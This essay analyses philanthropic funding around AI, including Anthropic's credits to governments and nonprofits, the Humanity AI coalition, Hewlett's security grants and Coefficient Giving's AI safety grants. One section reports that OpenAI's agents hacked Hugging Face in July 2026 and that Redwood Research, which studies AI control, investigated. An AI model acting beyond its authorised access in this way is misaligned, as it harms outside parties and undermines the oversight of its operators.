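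Credits also create dependence. A team with free access to Claude will write its instructions for Claude, connect its records to it and train its staff on how it behaves. After four years, someone has to pay for access or move the product to a different model. Moving means repeating the safety tests, because a different model will make different mistakes.

Suppose a health ministry would have to spend $3 million to switch AI suppliers, and it counts the savings from switching over three years. Its current supplier could then charge almost $1 million a year more than a competitor without making it worthwhile to switch. In general, the limit on the extra yearly charge is the switching cost divided by the number of years over which the buyer counts the savings. These figures are invented, and Anthropic has given no sign of planning such a charge. But a ministry should find out its switching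 cost before it accepts free credits, while it can still choose a design that keeps that cost low.

Governments may worry more about depending on a foreign company than about price. If a ministry uses Claude to help detect outbreaks, a foreign company decides when to change or retire a system that the country's health service relies on. Janet Zhou, one of the foundation's directors, told Reuters that the programme's emphasis on public goods came partly from governments' fears about "proprietary lock-in and sovereignty".

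The public goods include datasets, maps of what students need to learn, and benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Any developer can train on a public dataset of local crops, and a ministry can use a benchmark to see whether a cheaper model would do. A ministry that leaves Claude can take the data with it, but would have to replace the improvements Anthropic is making to Claude for farming and the connectors it is building to let Claude work with other systems. Anthropic is also helping to create benchmarks on which Claude will compete, so someone independent ought to check that they don't favour Claude.

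The Gates Foundation has protected itself better than its grantees. It works with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, so it can turn to another company if one disappoints it, but a small nonprofit that has built its only product on one model cannot. NextLadder's grantees may have the same problem. When NextLadder launched, Anthropic promised it about $1.5 million a year, roughly 1% of what NextLadder now plans to spend annually. For that sum, Anthropic became the first AI partner of a fund that intends to create a new market. In August 2026, Anthropic hosted an event for students' tools at its headquarters, announced in NextLadder Ventures' *MIT and Harvard Graduate Students Unveil New "Navigation Technology" Tools* (2026).

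As an alternative, Masie's letter calls for governments to subsidise open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so that South African organisations don't have to pay foreign companies for each use. They could adapt these models for local languages and keep the data in the country. This would remove most of the dependence on a single lab, but it requires computers, power and engineers, which Masie says are hard to get. Free credits solve a start-up's immediate problem, but a foundation that wants the start-up to be able to leave its AI provider later could also pay for local computing, or make its grant conditional on the product working with at least two models.

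### Adoption before evidence

Funders have so far described these products mostly by how many people use them and what they cost. Rasa Legal reports that it has helped more than 30,000 people see their criminal records and has cleared more than 5,000 records since 2022. For MahaVISTAAR, the reported figure is the cost per farmer. In the Gates Foundation's *Annual Report 2025*, the evidence for AI tools that help identify high-risk patients is a visit to a Kenyan maternity hospital that uses them. None of this measures whether people are better off than they would have been without the product.

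Rasa has the easiest case to make. NextLadder's chief executive, Ryan Rippel, cites research showing that people earn more once their records are cleared. If that is right, Rasa only needs to show that it clears records that would otherwise have stayed on file. A product that gives advice has more to prove, because the advice may be wrong, and users may ignore it even when it is right.

*Leading AI Models Still Missing Critical Details When Giving Financial Advice* (NextLadder Ventures, 2026) reports on general-purpose models that NextLadder tested with the evaluation company Vals AI. The results give reason for caution about AI advice, and NextLadder deserves credit for publishing them even though it is a fund that promotes such advice. But it published them in November 2026, after it had made financial health one of its first areas for investment. The test also measured the models' answers,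 not what happened to people who followed them.

In December 2026 NextLadder, the Gates Foundation and two other funders set up a group to gather evidence on AI tools that help people find work, according to GitLab Foundation's *New Funder Collaborative Launches to Build Evidence on AI-enabled Career Navigation* (2026). A good trial would give the tool to randomly chosen jobseekers and compare their later employment with that of jobseekers who didn't get it. It would need about 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect a rise in employment from 50% to 55%. Funders with billions of dollars could pay for such a trial, which a start-up with a $300,000 award could hardly afford.

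In February 2026, Rhodri Davies, who directs the website Why Philanthropy Matters, told the Chronicle that the Gates Foundation was promoting generative AI while many of the tools were still largely untested, and that it should say more about its safeguards. Lucy Bernholz, an expert on technology and philanthropy, goes further, advising foundations and nonprofits to avoid AI platforms altogether and warning that "Agentic AI is not your friend" (Weiss, 2025, *AI Deserves CEO-Level Attention Now*). Agentic AI means systems that carry out tasks on their own.

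Almost all of the other 14 people Weiss interviewed thought nonprofits had to engage with AI. They were a small, hand-picked sample of leaders of foundations, nonprofits and membership groups, so their agreement is weak evidence. Jeff Hauser, who runs the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, disputes the assumption behind such views. His *Don't Presuppose AI Has an Inevitably Positive Purpose* (2026) responds to a report that treated foundations' reluctance to fund AI as a lack of understanding. Some foundations may understand AI well and still have decided against funding it.

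Bernholz's advice would keep nonprofits from depending on a lab and exposing clients' data, but it would also deny them tools that work. Hooks calls it "unacceptable" to keep new technology from people who are struggling, and if an AI tool does detect dangerous pregnancies, more people will die with every year of delay. Davies's complaint is easier to act on, because a funder can test a product while introducing it. OpenAI and the Gates Foundation can't equip 1,000 clinics and communities on the same day. If they chose the order by lot, those still waiting would show what happens without the tool, at little extra cost.

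## Humanity AI: ten foundations that chose governance and civil society

In October 2025 ten American foundations formed a coalition called Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years to give the public more say over AI. The money will go to grants, mostly for charities that study AI companies, press for rules, or help workers, students and artists make their own demands. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* excludes projects that mainly promote particular AI tools. The Gates Foundation and NextLadder, by contrast, fund work to get AI tools to more people.

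Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) names Omidyar and the MacArthur Foundation as co-chairs. The other members are the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. They chose five areas of work:

- Democracy, including free expression and access to trustworthy information.
- Education, so that AI in schools serves students.
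- Humanities and culture, including protection for artists against theft of their work.
- Labour and the economy, with AI that helps workers instead of replacing them.
- Security, which covers everything from driverless cars to automated lending decisions.

Each member must make grants in at least one of these areas, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025), so a foundation that funds only the arts can still count its grants towards the total.

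### How much of the $500 million is new

Members make "aligned grants" from their own budgets, with advice from the group, and also pay into a pooled fund. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a charity that runs projects for other funders, manages the fund.

The pool is probably a small part of the $500 million. Packard Foundation's public list of grants, *Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors*, shows $2.3 million over five years for Humanity AI. If all ten members gave that much, the pool would hold $23 million, less than 5% of the total. Richer members may well give more, but most of the money will almost certainly go out as members' own grants.

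That makes it hard to judge how much of the pledge is additional money. The MacArthur Foundation describes more than $500 million in "new investments", but at the launch the members did not say what they were already spending on AI. A foundation could renew a grant it already planned to renew and count it as aligned. If the ten were already giving $50 million a year to this kind of work, only half of the $500 million would be new.

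Some of the coalition's money is surely new. Four of its ten members, Doris Duke, Lumina, Mellon and Siegel, did not take part in a joint pledge on AI in 2023. The other six did, so their money is more likely to continue earlier work, although one of them, the MacArthur Foundation, was hiring a director for a new programme on AI and the economy when the coalition began.

### The coalitions of 2017 and 2023

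The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a $26 million fund started in 2017, mainly supported academics. It was based at the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and Omidyar Network was among its largest backers. It paid for research on topics such as algorithms in the courts, and ran a competition for projects on AI and the news. Such work trains people and gives later campaigners something to cite, but it seldom leads directly to a decision that anyone could trace to the fund.

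In November 2023 ten foundations announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, timed to coincide with a speech by Vice President Kamala Harris. The Ford Foundation described the projects as "ongoing work" that built on years of investment, and said the funders would meet in 2024 to take stock. The ten foundations didn't set targets, say over what period they would spend the money, or list the grants. Their grantees have produced research and advocacy since then, but outsiders can't tell which of it the pledge made possible.

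The foundations had more visible success with the White House, though it didn't last. Eric Sears, who directed MacArthur's grants on technology, wrote that President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI went "a long way" towards addressing concerns that public interest researchers and advocates had raised. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, undoing most of what a funder could have counted as a result in 2024.

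Humanity AI is easier to check than the 2023 pledge because it has staff and publishes the recipients and sizes of its pooled grants. Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026) announced Goldberg as Humanity AI's first executive director in July 2026, two months after the first grants. She had spent eight years at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds free software for the public interest, which gives her useful experience but also ties her to one of the companies the grantees criticise.

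### The grants of May 2026

Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes the pool's first round. Ten organisations got $500,000 each, the AI Civics project got $3 million, and the coalition set aside $10 million for an open call. The table sorts the first $8 million by the main kind of work each grant supports.

| Kind of work | Recipients | Amount |
|---|---|---|
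| Public discussion and participation | Data & Society and the Digital Public Library of America, for AI Civics | $3m |
| Policy research and advocacy | AI Now Institute, Center for Democracy and Technology, Council on Foreign Relations, TechEquity | $2m |
| Research and organising with affected communities | Distributed AI Research (DAIR) Institute, Center on Resilience & Digital Justice | $1m |
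| Guidance for institutions and companies | Student Defense, Partnership on AI | $1m |
| Journalism | Pulitzer Center | $0.5m |
| Art and technology | Kinfolk Tech | $0.5m |

Some of these could go in another row. For example, Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* counts the Council on Foreign Relations as a source of practical guidance, although the Council's grant is for "policy-relevant ideas and analysis". Siegel says the money is not for "thought pieces about what AI should be".

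About an eighth of the $8 million is practical in the strict sense that it will give institutions something they can use. Student Defense will help colleges, especially poorly funded ones, decide how to adopt AI. The Partnership on AI brings companies, academics and charities together to write guidance on responsible business practice. AI Civics is practical in a looser sense. It will bring people together in public libraries to discuss how their communities should use AI, but no company or council has to do what they decide.

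Policy work can also be practical. A memo for a legislator who has to vote next month can be more useful than a toolkit that nobody uses. AI Now gives technical advice to lawmakers who otherwise often rely on the industry for it, according to Fast Company's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's grant shows how close the work comes to lobbying. Ford describes it as covering "legislative, and regulatory engagement", while Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) mentions only regulatory engagement. The difference may be accidental. But the pool gives the foundations a little more room to support lobbying than their own grants do, because Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, as a public charity, can fund some lobbying with money the foundations haven't earmarked for that purpose.

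MacArthur's own first $10 million of aligned grants went to more conventional recipients. AI Now, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics each received $2 million, and the rest went to five other research and policy groups. About 30% of the total supports a global forum at the LSE and a series of international dialogues run by the think tank New America. Only one grant, $500,000 to the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, pays for building AI infrastructure, which is for civil society groups to use.

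Applicants to the open call could ask for between $75,000 and $1 million for work in education, labour or the arts, led by the people AI affects. At those sizes, $10 million would pay for 10 to 133 projects. Grantees could campaign for rules or against a particular use of AI, or they could build tests that cover neglected communities, methods of auditing AI systems, or datasets whose contributors have consented. Research with no action attached and courses that mainly teach people to use AI tools are ineligible. Applications closed on 21 October 2026 (Humanity AI, 2026), and the mix of winners will largely decide whether the pool's first $18 million goes mostly to ideas or to working projects.

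### Money that companies won't provide

The coalition bases its case for grants on AI companies having little reason to pay for their own critics. Sears added that the companies were spending heavily on lobbying and could not be relied on to act alone. If critics can't earn revenue or attract investors, foundation money should make an unusually large difference to them, which means a is close to 1 in the earlier formula.

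That is plausible for critics as a group but less certain for any one of them. AI Now received $2 million from MacArthur and $500,000 from the pool, and the Hewlett Foundation, which isn't a member, also funds it. The Pulitzer Center and Data & Society also have money from both MacArthur and the pool. When several funders like the same organisation, each can reasonably wonder whether the others would have covered its share. A $500,000 grant could also transform a small group like Kinfolk Tech but will hardly change the Council on Foreign Relations, a century-old think tank. The open call, which seeks applicants who have never thought they had a role in AI, is more likely to reach groups that nobody else would fund.

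Companies do pay for some outside scrutiny. Large technology firms founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 and take part in its work. Money from AI also reaches community groups that have no quarrel with the industry. According to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the OpenAI Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 local organisations in December 2025, about five times the $8 million that Humanity AI's pool gave in its first round. Recipients can spend the money as they choose, but a charity that hopes for another grant may hesitate to campaign against OpenAI. Humanity AI's $8 million is more useful to critics than its size suggests, because money that doesn't depend on an AI company's goodwill is scarce.

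### From a study to a company's decision

Timnit Gebru founded the DAIR Institute in 2021. In 2018, she and Joy Buolamwini had published *Gender Shades*, the best known of the facial recognition studies whose authors had support from Ford and MacArthur. *Gender Shades* tested commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems were wrong up to about 35% of the time for darker-skinned women and less than 1% of the time for lighter-skinned men.

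IBM and Microsoft, whose systems were in the study, soon released more accurate versions. In June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon barred police from using its system for a year. The protests explain the timing, but the research probably explains why companies under pressure over racism in policing restricted this product, since its error rates were public by then.

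The researchers deserve part of the credit for the decision, and their funders deserve part of the credit for the researchers' work. Humanity AI's $500,000 grant to Gebru's institute came six years later and played no part. Humanity AI is betting that the institute will do something comparable. Credit for the changes to OpenAI's restructuring is just as hard to divide.

### Why governance grants are hard to measure

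Most governance grants have less evidence of impact than the facial recognition study. Many people shape a law, officials rarely explain who persuaded them, and the harms a rule prevents can't be observed. The groups that know most about a grant's effects are also seeking further funding, which gives them a reason to overstate their influence.

A grant can also be worthwhile even though its effect is too small to detect. Suppose a grant of $500,000 raises the chance of a good law from 50% to 51%, and the law is worth $100 million to the public. The grant is then worth $1 million, twice what it cost. But to detect a change of one percentage point reliably, a researcher would need about 40,000 comparable campaigns with the grant and 40,000 without it. There are nowhere near that many, so a funder couldn't tell from the results whether the grant was worth making.

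Products have the advantage of being easier to measure, at least in principle, because a funder can run a trial of a tool for jobseekers with a few thousand people. It doesn't follow that funders should prefer whatever is easiest to measure. With governance grants, they can still check the steps that have to come before a result: whether the group published what it promised, whether anyone with authority asked for it, and whether its wording appeared in a bill or a company's policy. Asking legislative staff, including those on the losing side, would give better evidence than asking the grantee.

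Such checks work best when the funder writes down beforehand what it expects. Humanity AI has published a purpose for each of its first grants, but few of the purposes would let an outsider recognise failure. An outsider could check whether Student Defense produces guidance that colleges use. It is hard to imagine what evidence would show that Kinfolk Tech had failed to "reimagine how people remember", which is the purpose of its grant.

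### Slow work and small sums

Critics could also object that foundations are too slow. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, largely accepts that they move slowly and defends the pace. In an essay about the AI arms race, he writes that meaningful change rarely comes from quick, reactive measures and that philanthropy does best when it builds lasting institutions. One of his examples is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments and philanthropists helped to create.

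The panel has lasted, but emissions kept rising for decades after it began, so it is an awkward model for a technology that changes in months. Sears, writing for the same foundation after the EU agreed its AI Act in December 2023, expected the next "three to five years" to be defining. That period would end between late 2026 and 2029, while Humanity AI's grants run until 2030. Humanity AI took seven months to make its first grants and will take well over a year to award its first open call. If Sears is right, it should spend more of its money early.

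The sums are also small compared with the industry's investment. Fast Company points out that $500 million is a quarter of what one start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, raised in its seed round. Palfrey told the magazine that even MacArthur's entire $9 billion would not come close to matching the industry, but he hoped the ten foundations could achieve more by sharing what they know than by working separately. Michele Jawando of Omidyar said the point was to "pull up a few more chairs at the table".

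Humanity AI's giving is better compared with political spending than with investment, since a start-up spends most of its seed round on computers and engineers rather than persuasion. The coalition is outmatched on both measures. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, as much as Humanity AI gives in a year across all five of its areas. Unlike a charity, it can also spend the money on elections.

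Jawando's reply is reasonable up to a point. Legislators who hear only from the industry may change their minds when somebody credible disagrees, and the first few critics in a debate probably influence them more than the fiftieth lobbyist does. But being heard matters little if the industry's campaign spending decides who wins the next election. The coalition's money is therefore likely to achieve the most where campaign spending matters least, such as in the courts, before regulators, in workplaces and in the press.

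Some members also pay to build AI. MacArthur, a co-chair of the coalition, doesn't treat criticism and policy as enough on their own. It helped launch Current AI, a partnership of governments, companies and foundations that began in 2025 with $400 million for open datasets and other AI in the public interest. MacArthur says the partners hope to raise $2.5 billion over five years, which would be five times the size of Humanity AI.

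### Hewlett's security grants

The Hewlett Foundation has funded similar work but argued for it differently. Early in 2026 it announced $10 million in exploratory grants to 13 recipients for the security of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing (Hewlett Foundation, 2026). The main recipients are a laboratory at Stanford's Hoover Institution that tries to anticipate technological surprises and one at Vanderbilt University that develops defences against deepfakes and other synthetic propaganda. Most of the others are think tanks, including RAND, the Atlantic Council and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

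Hewlett's president, the physicist Amber Miller, calls for a practical, non-ideological approach that protects critical infrastructure and keeps people safe without holding back innovation. Hewlett focuses on threats such as an attacker using AI to shut down a hospital, whereas Humanity AI focuses on who has power over AI. Hewlett's focus is easier to present to a conservative government. Condoleezza Rice, a Republican former secretary of state who directs the Hoover Institution, endorsed the grants, saying that built-in security makes products more valuable.

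The two approaches overlap more than their language suggests. AI Now and the Council on Foreign Relations have received money from both Hewlett and Humanity AI's pool. An organisation that wants companies held responsible for faulty AI can describe the fault to one funder as an injustice and to another as a vulnerability, and do much the same research for both.

Security work can be easier to measure. A hospital's network either withstands a test attack or fails it, and a deepfake detector has an error rate. But this is truer of the laboratories than of the think tanks, whose influence on policy is as hard to trace as anybody else's. The security framing also leaves out harms such as a hiring system rejecting older applicants, which can happen even if the system is perfectly secure.

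In July 2026, only a few months after the first grants, Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced a five-year, $100 million programme to defend infrastructure, reduce weaknesses in new technologies and support rules for them around the world. The exploratory grants had probably produced little evidence by then, so Hewlett seems to have acted more on the idea than on early results. It also says it wants to work with technology companies while civil society stays independent. Its chair, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, sits on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the foundation has a close view of both civil society and the companies.

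### Endowments that may own what grantees criticise

The members of Humanity AI fund their grants from invested wealth, and few large portfolios now avoid companies that profit from AI. A rule that Ford's grantees fought for could easily lower these companies' share prices by 1%. If a tenth of Ford's $16 billion endowment were invested in them (a hypothetical figure), that fall would cost Ford $16 million, nearly as much as all the pooled grants announced in 2026.

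Ford and Omidyar announced their purchases of Anthropic shares when they made them. The ten members did not mention their investments when they announced the coalition or its first grants. Private foundations must list their holdings in public annual tax returns, but shares held through a fund usually appear only under the fund's name, and the returns come out long after the year they describe. Mozilla has a more direct tie, since most of its revenue has long come from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox.

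Investment staff and grantmaking staff usually work separately, so the people who chose AI Now and TechEquity may not have known what their own foundations owned. Both organizations want AI companies held to account, and both received grants, but the public cannot see which critics the members turned down.

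## Coefficient Giving: one donor's weight in AI safety and policy

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gives more to AI safety and governance than any other philanthropic funder. Most of its money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whereas ten foundations share the decisions in Humanity AI. Coefficient therefore has a large influence on which researchers work in the field and which think tanks and training programmes exist. Critics say it has used that influence to spread a single view of AI.

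### Whose money it is

Coefficient is a limited liability company with several affiliated nonprofits, according to The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free advice*. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff and relies on Coefficient to find and recommend grants, according to Tuna, who chairs Coefficient, in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the most cost-effective charities, and became independent in 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

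Coefficient has directed about $7 billion since 2014 and is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. About half of the 2026 money is for global health charities that GiveWell recommends, an increase Coefficient describes as a one-off. Other donors supplied a little over $200 million of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient directed in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). So Tuna and Moskovitz provided about four-fifths.

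Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient committed $168 million to AI work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The commitments are for technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which means recruiting people and helping organisations grow. These figures exclude biosecurity, so Coefficient's AI commitments are larger than Manifund's list implied.

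More than $1 billion for AI, $1 billion for global health and $150 million for biosecurity add up to more than $2 billion. The most likely explanation is that the AI figure counts multi-year grants in full when Coefficient approves them. In 2026, for example, Coefficient's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a Coefficient grant of $22.7 million in October, a third of that amount. AI organisations are therefore probably receiving less than $1 billion from Coefficient in 2026.

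### Research, policy and training

Tuna told Stanford PACS that the AI programme does three things. It pays for ways to see what advanced systems can do, including tests for dangerous abilities and journalism about AI. It funds technical and policy safeguards against the worst risks. It also helps people into careers in AI safety and governance.

Technical safety research received $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, according to the chief executive's letter. If the two sets of totals use the same categories, technical research rose from 27% to 45% of Coefficient's AI commitments. Neither document includes a figure for governance, so finding one requires adding up individual grants.

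The public record of those grants is incomplete. By 1 November 2026, Manifund had found 88 grants for the year in the two main funds. They totalled $287 million, less than the $352 million Coefficient says it committed in August alone. One missing grant was Coefficient's largest ever for AI safety, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

Coefficient's funding for training began with much smaller sums. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. MATS has grown from five fellows in its first group to around 100 at a time. It accepts 4–7% of applicants and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Many of them probably wanted that career before they applied, so the 80% figure overstates MATS's effect. Still, the first grant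 probably made more difference per dollar than later ones, because the project barely existed at the time. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, discloses that his wife now works at MATS.

Coefficient says its main constraint is staff time. Muehlhauser (2026), one of its AI team leaders, estimates in a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year and might direct more than $100 million. To move faster, Coefficient now usually requires only one person's active approval besides the main investigator's. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to interest mathematicians in AI safety, while Humanity AI took seven months to make its first grants. Coefficient's speed is useful in a field that changes so quickly, but its approval rule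 also lets two people decide a typical grant.

### Nunn-Lugar and the reasons for funding governance

Open Philanthropy's late-2020 essay *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* explains why the organisation funds governance, and begins with a precedent. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and others wrote a report for it on the danger of losing control of Soviet weapons, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect". The senators introduced a law that provided hundreds of millions of dollars to secure and dismantle the weapons, and by 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

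The essay uses Nunn-Lugar only to show how much technology governance can achieve, and does not claim that AI resembles loose nuclear weapons. But one of its footnotes quotes Carter's recollection that Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when he briefed them, so the foundations may have sped up or improved a law that would have passed anyway. This makes it hard to say how much credit the funders deserve, even in Coefficient's chosen example.

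Nunn-Lugar also shows that foundations can be closely involved in making a law without paying for a conventional lobbying campaign. Private donors paid for the research, a foundation president introduced the researchers to the senators, and Carter stayed after the meeting to help draft the bill. Critics of Coefficient object to much the same methods.

Open Philanthropy's main worry about governance was that it might fund something harmful. Tighter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, or might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. The essay calls this "sign uncertainty", meaning that nobody knows whether reaching a goal would be good or bad. It gives a numerical example. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is:

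0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit

Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that it does 100 units of harm:

0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit

The second grant is still twice as likely to do good as harm, but it is worth only half as much as the first. This is why Open Philanthropy was more willing to fund work that might achieve nothing than work that might backfire.

The essay therefore favours research into which policies would help, training for people who might work on them, and advice to governments and companies. It also supports advocacy for a few goals that Open Philanthropy already thought worthwhile, such as better ways of gaining confidence that advanced systems are safe. It lists 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that were at least partly for governance. The essay's rough estimate is that 22 of them were more than 90% for governance. Many grants went to think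 tanks and university centres, including RAND, the Center for a New American Security and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The list also includes the 2017 grant to OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, once spent much of its AI governance budget on working out which policies to support. It quickly increased its policy grants after ChatGPT brought AI to public attention, according to Campos and Schiff. In 2026 it hired Caleb Watney, co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, to oversee US AI policy and government relations, according to its newsletter.

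### Redwood's investigation of OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in researchers from two nonprofits, Redwood Research and METR, to investigate. Redwood studies how to use AI models safely even if the models are trying to deceive the people in charge of them. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, TNW reports.

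Coefficient had given Redwood $36,566,000 for technical safety research in November 2025. It did not commission the investigation, since the grant came eight months before the hack, but its money kept a team of experts available when OpenAI needed one. Coefficient had also supported Redwood when it was a new institution, with four grants totalling $9.42 million, according to Open Philanthropy. In 2026, Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million for Redwood for the next two years. These grants alone come to about $116 million.

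In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said that infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He was praising his own organisation's grants, but Redwood's early history supports the claim. Redwood had no product to sell when it began, and its research was useful to the public long before any company had a reason to pay for it. Berger also said that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff, and that people trained at organisations like Redwood could later work for regulators.

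However, OpenAI chose the investigators and let them in. Coefficient's money gave Redwood no right of access, and OpenAI could have chosen a more lenient team or nobody. Redwood did not depend on OpenAI for income, so it could report unwelcome findings without losing a client, but OpenAI could still decline to invite it again. Outsiders would need a law or a binding agreement to get access that a lab can't refuse. Grants to Redwood and grants for governance work are therefore worth more together than separately.

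### One outlook in a small field

Campos and Schiff estimate that by 2023 Open Philanthropy had given $330 million to reduce extreme AI risks. In their account, the field first centred on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers favoured theory and thought AI safety extremely difficult. From about 2015 a more optimistic group gained influence. Its leading members were Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy. They preferred experiments and close work with the companies building AI. Open Philanthropy then acted on its preferences by funding training, conferences, fellowships and new organisations.

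This is better evidence of a donor's influence than grant size alone, because the field moved towards what the donor believed. But AI models also became good enough to experiment on, which would have drawn researchers away from pure theory whoever was paying.

A donor can shift the balance of opinion in a field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 50 researchers favour one approach and 50 favour another, and a donor then hires 100 more who all favour the first. Three-quarters of the field now favours that approach, so lawmakers who ask what most experts think will get a different answer than before. Asking grantees whether the donor ever told them what to say would miss this kind of influence.

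Other scholars have called AI safety a "near-monoculture". Campos and Schiff trace this partly to the rationalist community that grew up around the blog LessWrong, before Open Philanthropy had an AI programme. Open Philanthropy probably reinforced a shared culture more than it created one. Campos and Schiff also warn that funders' friendships and other ties with AI companies could make them reluctant to support anything hostile to those companies.

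Berger gave a partial reply in his letter, writing that Coefficient has no single theory of how to make AI go well and spreads its bets. He also warned against thinking that the funder has all the answers and treating grantees almost as subcontractors. Two months later, though, Muehlhauser explained that Coefficient was putting more effort into creating grantees itself. Staff identify a gap, look for a founder and help that person start. Muehlhauser's examples include a credible scorecard for AI companies and more independent auditors. Nobody suitable had applied to fill many of these gaps, so the method is reasonable. But a founder recruited and funded by Coefficient to do a job it designed is less likely to challenge its assumptions.

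The pool of grantmakers is narrow too. Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient can hire generalists straight out of university, and named four colleagues it had hired early in their careers. A commenter replied that the new graduates among them had all gone to Harvard or Oxford.

More donors with different views would protect the field better than Coefficient's good intentions can. Based on Manifund's figures, Coefficient's share of AI safety giving will probably fall from 72% in 2025 to about 54% in 2026. But Moskovitz funds some of the apparent competition. He is providing $29 million of the roughly $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and he pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Both use outside evaluators to recommend grants, which gives other people more say over this money, but it still comes from the same fortune.

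### Fellows in Congress and the attack from the White House

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which describes itself as nonpartisan. Critics feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention away from harms such as bias to speculative catastrophes, and encourage rules that would benefit the leading labs.

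The arrangement gave Open Philanthropy a route to the people drafting AI policy. Fellows bring knowledge that a congressional office can't easily afford, and busy legislators may rely on them heavily. But legislators still decide what to propose and how to vote, so the fellowships alone do not show capture.

Politico reported later in 2023 that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were also supporting AI fellows in Congress, through a scientific association. Without foundation-funded fellows, Congress might have relied more on industry-funded ones. The more direct solution is for Congress to hire its own experts, or at least to publish who pays for each fellow.

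David Sacks made a much broader attack in November 2025, arguing that "propaganda money", much of it from Open Philanthropy, had turned Americans against AI. His evidence included polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans, according to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. But China and the United States differ in their media, politics and recent economic growth, as well as in how much donors spend on AI safety. Sacks's claim would be better supported by evidence that opinion changed after the donors' campaigns, or changed more among the people those campaigns reached.

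Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a blog sympathetic to effective altruism, offered Roytburg a useful counter-argument. If the donors had manufactured public distrust, the public should share more of their fears about extinction, but most people worry instead about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. Sacks also had his own interests, as a venture capitalist who had long opposed regulating AI.

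Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential but also posed risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognise, and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. This reply answers the accusation of spreading panic, but not the complaint that one funder pays for so many of the people in the debate.

The complaint is fair because Coefficient's grantees do such different jobs. A journalist could take figures from Epoch AI, ask Redwood about a security incident and read background in the newsletter Transformer without noticing that Coefficient is a major funder of all three. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* discloses that Coefficient is the newsletter's main funder, and in the same paragraph describes awkward ties between Coefficient's founders and Anthropic. Coefficient's money has evidently not stopped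 the newsletter from writing about such ties. Readers seldom get such a disclosure when a think-tank report or news article quotes a grantee.

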